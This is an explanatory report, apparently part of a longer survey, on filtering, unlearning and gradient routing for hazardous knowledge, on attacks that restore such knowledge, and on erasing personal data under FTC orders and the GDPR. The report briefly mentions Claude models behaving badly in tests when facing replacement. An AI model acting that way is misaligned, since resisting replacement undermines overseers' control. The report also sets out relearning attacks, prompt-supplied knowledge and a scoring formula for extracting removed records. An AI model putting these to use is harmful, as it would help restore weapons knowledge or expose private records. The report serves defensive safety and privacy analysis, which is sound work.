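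The researchers ran the same attack on a model protected by circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a trained model's internal state when the model processes hazardous text. That model soon regained its hazardous capabilities. It also regained them when the researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia articles, though the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

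The filtered models were vulnerable to one attack, which altered their internal state directly and was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions. The attack failed when the options were hidden, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect it improved the models' test-taking more than their knowledge of biology.

The cost of computing power would not stop an attacker. The 305-million-token attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data is the real obstacle, since WMDP's questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the study, says in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the filter is meant to hold off people who have little data, and that the team doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data.

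A developer can also combine filtering with unlearning during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of their training data, then ran one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text after every 50 ordinary training steps. To test the result, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many fine-tuning tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

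| Method | Tokens needed, 113-million-weight model | Tokens needed, 1-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, the attack took about 20 times as long with gradient ascent during pretraining as with filtering alone. Adding RMU after pretraining barely helped. Gradient ascent is usually destructive when applied to a finished model, but here ordinary training could repair the damage between steps. The larger model's loss on general text was almost the same as the unfiltered model's, and its performance in biology fell only slightly more than it did with filtering alone.

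Two million tokens is still very little text, about 335 papers of the average length used in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The 100,000 tokens that undid filtering alone are about 16 such papers.

This result concerns predicting medical papers, so it does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who tested question answering and found that filtered models had not caught up after 305 million tokens. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their writing style, without learning much medicine. The attacked models were trained further on medical papers, while the unfiltered model that set the target was not. Answering questions requires knowing the facts, and in *DETER* too, at the end of a longer attack, the larger models that had undergone gradient ascent still did worse on medical questions than models with filtering alone. Anyone who claims that a model "resists fine-tuning"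 therefore needs to specify what the attacker was trying to recover.

Teaching a model false information has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers with errors and added these versions to the last stage of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

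### Storing hazardous knowledge in removable weights

Filtering gives a developer one model with one fixed set of knowledge. A company that wanted to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. Gradient routing can avoid the second training run by letting the developer decide which weights each kind of text may change, and later delete the weights that learned from hazardous text.

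Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a version the company developed with AE Studio. GRAM adds groups of extra neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model, with one module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but only the virology module changes. On general text, the model trains in the usual way. The modules resemble FlexOlmo's removable experts, except that a single training run produces the whole model, including the modules.

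The researchers tested GRAM with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run produced 16 possible models. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and GRAM resisted a small amount of further training about as well too. Deletion did not harm general performance, whereas earlier attempts to confine memorised text to reserved neurons had damaged the model.

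GRAM matched filtering at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it may never do so.

Gradient routing may tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a hacking tutorial, every weight in the model can learn from it. If the same tutorial goes unlabelled under gradient routing, the general weights can learn from it too, but they may learn less because the cybersecurity module has already learned most of what the tutorial teaches. Suppose the general weights alone would give the correct next token a probability of 30%, and the module raises this to 90%. A training step changes the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the module reduces this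 factor from 0.7 to 0.1. The reduction depends on the module being switched on when the model trains on the unlabelled text.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested selective gradient masking, a form of gradient routing that prevents hazardous text from changing any weights outside a set reserved for it. They removed one language from a small bilingual model, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the text was mislabeled, the method kept more of the wanted knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of removal.

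*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports, though, that filtering can also tolerate some wrong labels, given enough computing power. The opposite mistake, labelling harmless text as hazardous, does less damage with gradient routing than with filtering. Ordinary users lose what the model learned from that text, but trusted users keep it because their version includes the module.

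For someone who can only use the reduced model, deleting a module is much like filtering. But the developer still has the complete version, so it can say "this version doesn't include the virology module" but not "our model never learned virology". It also has to protect the module from theft.

### When the knowledge comes from elsewhere

A model can use information it has never trained on if someone puts that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude wrote from the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant summary was in the prompt.

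Search tools can undermine the removal or withholding of hazardous knowledge, because a model can look up what it hasn't memorised, and the user may not need to know what to search for. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down this concern, arguing that anyone with a search tool could find and read the same documents without a model's help.

O'Brien (2026) no longer finds that argument convincing. He writes that models have become much better at carrying out work, and that although he knows how to program, he gets a lot of help from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments. Similarly, an expert's advice can help someone who already has the textbook. O'Brien now worries that his paper was too optimistic about filtering.

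A capable model might also infer some of the filtered facts from related science, as models in *Connecting the Dots* inferred a city's identity from its distances to other cities. A developer could filter more broadly to prevent this, but the model would then lose more of the biology that doctors and researchers need. Anthropic acknowledges that some hazardous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM could separate them.

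The effect of model size is unclear. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites tests on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more as the models grew. The gap between GRAM models with and without a module also widened with size. But larger models are also better at reading documents and reasoning from them, and none of these tests measured that ability. The tests support the claim that filtering keeps facts out of the weights of fairly small models, but they provide much less evidence about what a frontier model with a search tool could do.

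### Safeguards for closed models

A company that keeps its weights private can limit the misuse of information in the prompt by screening what users ask and what the model answers, watching for suspicious patterns across conversations, and closing accounts. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the company can update its filters the same day without retraining the model.

A company can also control which users get hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive documents only when it is serving trusted users. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes leaving the knowledge in the model and training it to refuse unless a special control token comes before its answer. The company's software adds the token, and a user who pastes it into a prompt still gets a refusal. This method suppresses the knowledge, and it would be useless in an open-weight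 model because anyone who runs the model can add the token.

In a 2025 report on its protections against weapons misuse, Anthropic listed several ways around these safeguards, including powerful jailbreaks, exemptions for trusted users and theft of the weights, though it considered these unlikely to succeed. It also wrote that its protection was weaker where an attacker needed only a little help, since a filter that stops a long series of questions may miss a single answer.

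A filter also works only if it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters had not covered conversations between its models and outside contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of these contractors.

The company then had a model check every message people sent during that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 of them came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could do this review only because it had kept the conversations. The developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people do with their copies.

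A closed developer can therefore make a promise about its service, such as "we screen every conversation for requests about biological weapons". Outsiders have to take the company's word for this, and the promise holds only while the company keeps screening and keeps the weights secure.

### Testing a model before releasing its weights

Developers of open-weight models can't add filters or monitoring to copies that run on other people's computers, so they have to rely mostly on limiting what the model itself can do, including after someone has modified it. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking abilities of these models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

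*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes filtering training data as the usual safeguard for models that train on genetic or protein sequences. For example, Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and ESM3-open's excluded a large set of viral proteins.

Developers of language models have published less about their filters. OpenAI said in its model card for gpt-oss, an open-weight family released in August 2025, that it had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data (Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that several other large developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how much difference it made. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a filter had more effect than the one in Anthropic's study,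 which left the model with two-thirds of its advantage over guessing.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tested what an attacker could do with it by fine-tuning private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. According to the model card, the copies did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned copy's score without any special training.

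This is better evidence than a test of the model as released, because it measures what someone could turn the model into. OpenAI also has more expertise in training than most attackers. But the company chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself. The conclusion also depends on the data and tools available in mid-2025. Attackers can use newer ones on the same weights, so a developer should date a statement like "our strongest fine-tuning attack did not reach this level" and describe the attack.

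Comparing a model with others that are already available has a different weakness. Each release may add only a little to what attackers already have, but it raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could lead to a dangerous model.

The Chinese company Moonshot made a similar comparison in October 2026, saying it did not want to release open weights that would push hacking abilities beyond what already existed. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to release the weights by 4 November. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the exercises on which the model practised by trial and error.

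On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Its failure rate was twice as high, but it still did better than Moonshot's previous model. O'Brien calls these results weak and points out that the headlines did not mention this. Hacking may also be harder to filter out than hazardous biology, because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep.

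Moonshot could accurately say, "We removed cybersecurity data, and the model's score on our test fell by 9.5 points." If the company said only that it had curbed the model's hacking ability, readers might think the model was safe to release, which the drop in score doesn't establish.

### Unlearning as an extra layer

Filtering and unlearning have different weaknesses, so a developer can benefit from using both. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models better resisted prompts that contained example questions and answers. Filtering alone could not stop models from answering hazardous questions when the prompt contained the answer, but the combination mostly did.

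But no combination survived an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then put the relevant paper in the prompt. Two safeguards are much better than one only if they don't fail together. If each stopped 90% of attacks independently, 1% would get past both. In an open-weight model, one short fine-tuning run can undo both refusal training and unlearning, so an attacker who gets past one has probably got past the other.

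Unlearning is therefore more useful in a closed model whose users can't fine-tune it. An attacker can then use only prompts, and even suppressing a capability can make attacks slower and easier for the company to notice. Unlearning may also help if a filter on the model's answers fails, as it did for Anthropic's contractors.

A developer might mistake unlearning for removal and relax its other safeguards. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, which would leave a model equivalent to one retrained without the material, and finds no method that reliably achieves it. A company that released a model's weights because of a low WMDP score could not withdraw them if someone later restored the knowledge.

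O'Brien is similarly concerned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution when attackers can still fine-tune a filtered model or give it the missing facts. He thinks an open-weight model would be safe only if it could neither learn the hazardous subject nor reason about it from a prompt, and researchers don't yet know how to build such a model.

Unless a model has withstood strong relearning attacks, its developer can reduce the risk of false confidence by making the release decision as if unlearning had not happened. The developer's description of the model should include test results with and without the filtered information supplied: "We filtered hazardous biology from the training data, and the model scored 34% on our test. After fine-tuning on 24,000 papers it scored higher, and with the relevant paper in the prompt it did almost as well as an unfiltered model." This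 is less reassuring than "the model doesn't know how to make a weapon", but a regulator can see from it what an attacker would need to supply.

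## Stored checkpoints, derived models and released weights

Retraining, unlearning or filtering produces a new set of weights and leaves every older copy unchanged. If a developer then tells Susan "our model did not train on your records", that may be true of the model customers now use, but dozens of other weight files may come from training that included her records.

### Where one record can end up

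Suppose a developer's pretraining data included a web page with Susan's medical record. The developer saved checkpoints during pretraining, fine-tuned the pretrained model into a chat model and a coding model, and distilled the chat model into a smaller one. A hospital licensed a copy of the chat model and fine-tuned it on its own computers. The developer also released the small model's weights to the public. When Susan asks for erasure, the developer deletes her record from the training data, repeats pretraining and builds a new chat model.

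| What remains | Influenced by Susan's record? | How to end the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Backups of the training data | They contain the record itself | Delete the record from each backup |
| Checkpoints from before the record appeared | No | Nothing to do |
| Later checkpoints | Yes | Delete them |
| Old chat model and its backups | Yes | Delete them |
| Coding model | Yes, through its starting weights | Fine-tune again from the new pretrained model |
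| Small distilled model | Yes, through the old chat model's predictions | Distil again from the new chat model, using text without the record |
| Hospital's version | Yes | The hospital has to replace it and repeat its own fine-tuning |
| Public downloads | Yes | The developer can't |

A single training record can affect many stored files. The K2-Horizon team usually kept one checkpoint every 5,000 steps. At that rate, pretraining would leave 90 checkpoints, and a record that first appeared at step 12,000 would have influenced 88 of them.

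To find every affected model, the developer needs to know which weights each of its models started from and which other models generated the text or predictions it was trained on. Without this information, a careful search could miss a model left over from an employee's forgotten experiment two years ago.

Old copies are also a problem for the developer with the dangerous model. A checkpoint saved just before unlearning still has all the hazardous knowledge, and one saved before safety training may not even refuse to share it. A thief who stole either checkpoint could get the knowledge without a relearning attack.

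### Why developers keep old weights

Developers have good reasons to keep checkpoints. They may need to go back to one when training goes wrong or a released update turns out badly. An auditor can't check a training log without the checkpoints it refers to. Old weights can also be evidence, since an author needs the model to show that it memorised her book.

Storage is cheap, too. The 88 affected checkpoints would take up about 67 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives.

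Anthropic has promised to keep some of its old weights. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on 4 November, the company committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases, and of future models that its staff use significantly, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons:

- Some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and keeping the weights might make replacement less of a threat to them.
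- Some users value particular models.
- Researchers can learn from old models.
- Models might have interests that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason.

The announcement listed no exceptions, but Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as of late November 2026, makes one for "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. The constitution also extends the promise, with Anthropic now saying it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

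A promise to keep a model's weights conflicts with a promise to delete every model influenced by a particular person's record. If the record influenced a released Claude model, Anthropic could delete it from its training data, leave it out of the next model and stop offering the old one. But destroying the old model's weights would break Anthropic's pledge to keep the weights of released models, unless the law required it. The pledge doesn't cover most intermediate checkpoints, so Anthropic can delete those.

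People can sometimes keep using a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), paying users could still talk to it and others could request access through the company's programming interface. Anthropic has not promised this for every model, because running old models costs much more than storing them.

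A developer with a preservation policy can still give Susan an accurate answer: "We deleted your record from our training data, and our current model did not train on it. We are keeping one earlier model that did, and we no longer offer it to anyone." She may not be satisfied, but she would know that the developer has kept a model trained on her record, and she could object to that.

### Comparing the models before and after removal

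Even if the developer retrains without Susan's record, keeping the old model can also make that record easier to extract. Someone with access to both models can compare them for clues to what the developer removed.

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could recover text that had been removed from a model's fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two small language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, then went back to the pretrained weights and repeated the fine-tuning without a random tenth of the data. This is exact unlearning of the fine-tuning data, but it leaves pretraining unchanged. The attacker has both fine-tuned versions, or at least saved next-token probabilities from the old one. The attacker also knows the beginning of each removed passage and tries to recover the rest.

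To choose each token, the attack gives every candidate a score:

score = p_new × (p_old / p_new)^w

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the old and new models assign to the token, and w is the weight on the difference between them. Wu and colleagues set w to 2 for Phi and 1.4 for Llama.

Suppose the text so far is "Susan's diagnosis is". The old model gives "hypertension" a probability of 40% and "psoriasis" 30%, so on its own it would output "hypertension". The new model still gives "hypertension" 40%, because it is a common diagnosis, but gives "psoriasis" only 5%. With w = 2, "hypertension" scores 0.4 and "psoriasis" scores 0.05 × 6² = 1.8, so the attack selects "psoriasis", the word that Susan's record had made more likely.

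The formula can also give meaningless tokens high scores. If such a token's probability fell from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻²⁰, its score would be 100, although neither model would ever write it. The attack therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the old model is at least one hundred-thousandth that of the most likely token.

The table shows how often each approach recovered every missing word in the right order.

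| Removed data | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU biographies | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| General biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| General biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

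Wu and colleagues also tried the attack on 1,000 invented medical notes, assuming the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The attack recovered none of the removed notes from the new version alone, 14% from the old version alone, and 21% from the two together.

Retraining worked, since the new versions revealed almost nothing by themselves. In most of the tests, more than half of the attack's success came from the old version, which an attacker could have exploited even if the developer had never retrained. But comparing the old and new versions increased the leak, and for Phi it more than doubled the success rate on news articles and biology papers.

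Fine-tuning made two or three passes over the data. A record that appears once in pretraining would usually leave a weaker trace, and the study didn't test whether the attack could find it. The result applies most directly to a company that fine-tunes a model on customers' or patients' records and later removes some of them.

Hiding one person's removal among other changes worked poorly in the tests. Removing a larger or smaller share of the data made little difference to the attack, so handling many requests together may save computing without protecting Susan. Adding unrelated text to the second training run, up to ten times as much as the developer had removed, reduced the attack's success only slightly. Adding random noise to the training steps worked better, but enough noise to cancel the attack's advantage left the model barely better on the remaining data than it was before fine-tuning.

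The more reliable defence is to make sure nobody else has the old version. If a company has kept its weights private, it can delete the old files once the replacement works, or at least limit access to a few employees. It can't delete probabilities that an outsider has already saved, but a service that returns only text doesn't provide them.

### Orders to destroy models

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models along with the data used to build them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this in several settlements. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. According to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, over data taken from Facebook users.

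The best-documented case is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public images to develop facial recognition technology, which it also sold to businesses. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" using the biometric information of Ever's users. Later orders used similar wording, including one concerning WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its children's app Kurbo. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022), a newsletter article from the law firm Wiley, quotes that order's terms.

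| Case | Models the company had to delete |
|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Those that "originated, in whole or in part, from" the Facebook data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Those "developed in whole or in part using" users' biometric information |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Those "developed in whole or in part using" children's personal information |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Those "derived in whole or in part" from photos and videos of shoppers |

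The words "in part" make these orders broad. They seem to cover a model fine-tuned from affected weights, because the photos helped produce its starting point. The word "derived" also seems to cover a model distilled from an affected model's predictions, though less obviously. If the FTC applied the same wording to a language model trained on the web, the developer could have to delete the whole model and everything built on it because of one illegally collected record.

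This severity is deliberate. *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) says the FTC should deprive wrongdoers of technology they built by unlawfully collecting images of people's faces. Approximate unlearning wouldn't achieve that, since the company would keep a model that had benefited from the data.

The FTC relied on sworn statements to check that Everalbum had complied. The company had to confirm the deletion in writing under penalty of perjury and file a full report after a year. The FTC could also demand records and interview willing employees, and each violation of a final order could cost up to $43,280. The FTC agreed to make the report public after a privacy group requested it, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*.

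The company had changed its name to Paravision by the time its chief executive signed that report on 5 May 2022. The report covers the deletion in one sentence, which refers to the statements the company had already submitted. It doesn't list the deleted models or explain how the company looked for copies. It adds that the technology Paravision sells was not trained on information collected through Ever.

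A sworn statement gives an executive a strong reason to search thoroughly and tell the truth. But an honest executive can still overlook a backup, and no test of the remaining models would reveal the missed backup.

Compliance may also have been unusually easy for Paravision. A spokesperson told The Register, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that in September 2020, months before the settlement, the company had released a new model that did not use Ever users' data. A company whose main product depended on the model it was ordered to delete would have more to lose and more reason to interpret the order narrowly.

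The Everalbum order let the company keep anything it needed as evidence in a lawsuit or for another legal duty. The company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, then confirm the deletion within 30 days of the duty ending. A developer could answer Susan the same way: "We have deleted every copy we found except one, which a court has told us to keep. We will write to you when we delete it."

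If a company has shared copies, deleting its own isn't enough. The FTC therefore required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to direct third parties to delete the images they had collected through its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them. Such an instruction can work when the company knows who has the copies.

The FTC has since become less keen on the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given about three million users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the settlement did not require anyone to delete data. They quote FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available.

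The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and told a congresswoman's office on 16 April that it had deleted any models trained on the photos. Clarifai also said it had not shared the data with third parties. But the models may have been in use for years, and it is unknown whether any survive through licensing or in derived models.

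### Released weights can't be recalled

An open-weight developer usually can't even send an instruction like Rite Aid's, because it doesn't know who has downloaded the model. It can take down its download page and change the licence, but the files on other people's computers will keep working without any connection to the developer.

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight models, shortly after releasing it because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the weights, and some posted them online again, so the models remained available.

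Modified versions make recall even harder. Someone may have fine-tuned the model, compressed it or merged it with another, then shared the result under a new name. A search for exact copies of the original file would miss these versions.

For hazardous knowledge, this makes the release decision permanent, since people can use any later relearning attack on the old weights.

A developer that wants to honour Susan's request after releasing a model could retrain without her record and publish a corrected version. But anyone who kept the old version could then use Wu and colleagues' attack to compare the two. In the test on medical notes, having both versions would have raised an attacker's success rate to 21%, from 14% with the old version alone. Someone with only the corrected version would have recovered nothing. Publishing it is therefore probably better for Susan if most future users will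 switch to it, and worse if the people most interested in her already have the old one.

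## Erasure requests and privacy law

Susan can ask a developer to erase her medical record from its training data and its models. Privacy law determines how much of this she can demand.

### Receiving the request

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people in the European Union a right to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay" if at least one of six grounds applies:

- The company no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
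- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
- The company used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires the company to erase the data.
- The company collected the data while offering an online service to a child.

Developers that train on text from the web usually rely on "legitimate interests" rather than consent. This legal basis requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people in the data. Anyone whose data is processed on this basis can object, so Susan would probably use the third ground.

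She might also use the fourth, because the GDPR generally forbids companies to process health data without a specific justification, such as explicit consent. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of the permitted justifications fits model training neatly. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, would let some developers avoid the ban if they collected such data by accident. This would apply only if the developer's activity resembled a search engine's, the developer could not easily have predicted that the data would turn up, and the developer prevented the data from spreading.

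Article 17 also has exceptions. A company can keep data it needs for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, or a legal claim. It can also keep data for archiving, research or statistics if erasing it would seriously impair that work. A politician who wanted a chatbot to forget a corruption conviction might lose because of the exception for freedom of expression and information, but Susan's medical record is unlikely to fall under any of the exceptions.

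None of the exceptions covers erasure that is merely expensive or technically difficult. Cost matters only for a separate duty, which requires a company that has published the data to take reasonable steps to tell others about the request. So if the weights count as Susan's personal data, the developer can't refuse her request just because retraining costs too much.

The developer has one month to tell Susan what it has done, or up to three if the request is complex. It may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who she is. If it can show that it can't identify her in its data, it doesn't have to comply unless she supplies more information, such as the address of the web page that contained her record.

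Susan may not know that the developer has her record. In *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, reports that developers argued it would take disproportionate effort to inform everyone whose data they had scraped from the web. Campaigners replied that people can't reasonably expect processing that they can't see.

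### Whether weights are personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. On this view, Susan could ask the developer to delete her record from its training data and to stop its chatbot from revealing it, but she would have no claim over the weights.

The authority bases its technical argument on how a model breaks text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" is split into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü" in different contexts. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or their property. HmbBfDI argues that neither a token nor its relationship to other tokens does this.

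This argument would also imply that an ordinary text file can't contain personal data, because no single letter identifies anyone. Letters can identify people when they are in the right order, so the important question is whether someone can recover that order from the weights. This is sometimes possible, as a Llama model showed when it wrote out nearly all of *Harry Potter* from six tokens. The Munich copyright rulings rejected a similar argument about songs.

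The authority's legal argument is stronger. Under EU case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. HmbBfDI says that extracting training data takes expertise, time and access to the original data, since otherwise the attacker can't tell a real record from an invented one. Extraction might also be illegal in Germany. The effort may well be disproportionate for a record that appeared once in pretraining. But an attacker can check some results without the training data, for example by calling an extracted phone number.

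Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report. Other German regulators were less convinced. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the regulator in Baden-Württemberg said in October 2024 that numbers used to encode data can identify a person. Germany's federal commissioner said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025).

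The EDPB addressed the disagreement in December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. Regulators should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. To qualify, a model must pass two tests:

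1. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model is insignificant.
2. The likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

Both tests apply to "any data subject", meaning any person whose data the developer used, so a low average risk isn't enough. If a model were trained on data about 100 million people and an attacker could extract the data of one in a million, the model would still expose 100 people.

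Regulators have to consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the technology available. The EDPB accepts that a public model may therefore need tougher tests than one only a company's employees can use. It also says that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. A company that can't document its protections may breach the GDPR for that reason alone.

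Susan's chances therefore depend on how her record entered the model. If it appeared once in pretraining, the developer could point out that Banaei and colleagues' main test rarely detected such documents. The developer would have a much weaker case if it had fine-tuned a small model on her record several times, since Wu and colleagues recovered many passages from models trained that way.

The opinion may also allow unlearning that doesn't fully remove a record. In 2018, Austria's regulator accepted anonymizing data as a way of erasing it. By the same reasoning, a developer might comply with Article 17 by changing a model until nobody could reasonably extract Susan's record, even if the record still had some influence on the weights. An output filter might be enough for a chatbot whose weights are secure, but not for an open-weight model, because the EDPB requires regulators to consider direct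 access to the model. Relearning attacks would probably also count as a method reasonably likely to be used, since they can be cheap.

The two authorities also disagree about models trained unlawfully. HmbBfDI says another company can still use such a model lawfully. The EDPB agrees only if the model is anonymous. If it isn't, the EDPB says the company should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation.

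### Later rulings and the Digital Omnibus

In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks. The board had replaced people's names with codes before sending their comments to a consultancy. The court held that whether such data is personal can depend on whether the organisation holding it can identify the people. This reasoning suggests that a model's weights could be personal data for a developer that still has the training set, but not for every company that runs the model.

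The European Commission went further that November in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. It proposed writing this approach into the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor strongly opposed the change in February 2026, warning that it could weaken privacy protections and create legal uncertainty, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *Data protection update*.

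The proposed definition has since been withdrawn, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a summary of an October essay by the law professor Douwe Korff. Korff says attempts to revive it continue. For now, a developer should not base its answer to Susan on the narrower definition.

The Commission's original proposal also included a rule for health data and other sensitive information that a developer finds in a model despite trying to keep it out. The developer would have to remove the information or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the model from revealing it. This rule would give developers an exception for difficult erasure, which Article 17 lacks.

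EU law already accepts suppression for search engines. In a 2014 case against Google, the EU's highest court held that a search engine may have to stop listing a page in the results for a person's name, even if the page stays online. But a search engine links to pages that other people control, whereas a developer controls its model's weights, so the comparison only partly supports relying on output filters.

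### What regulators obtained in 2026

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its work with companies on AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss a product with the regulator before launching it in Europe, and the regulator recommends changes. The number of discussions about AI rose significantly, partly because of generative AI.

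Intervening before launch makes sense because training is so hard to undo. The Data Protection Commission's report has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but no separate section on erasure. The right to object is more useful before training starts, when a developer can still leave a person's data out.

In the UK, where the right to erasure is much the same, ten developers made or promised changes after the ICO examined how they used personal data. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists the developers as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards.

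The published examples mostly concern documents. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of development. Apple said it would describe its safety measures and the filters that exclude some data from training. None of these changes would remove Susan's record from an existing model.

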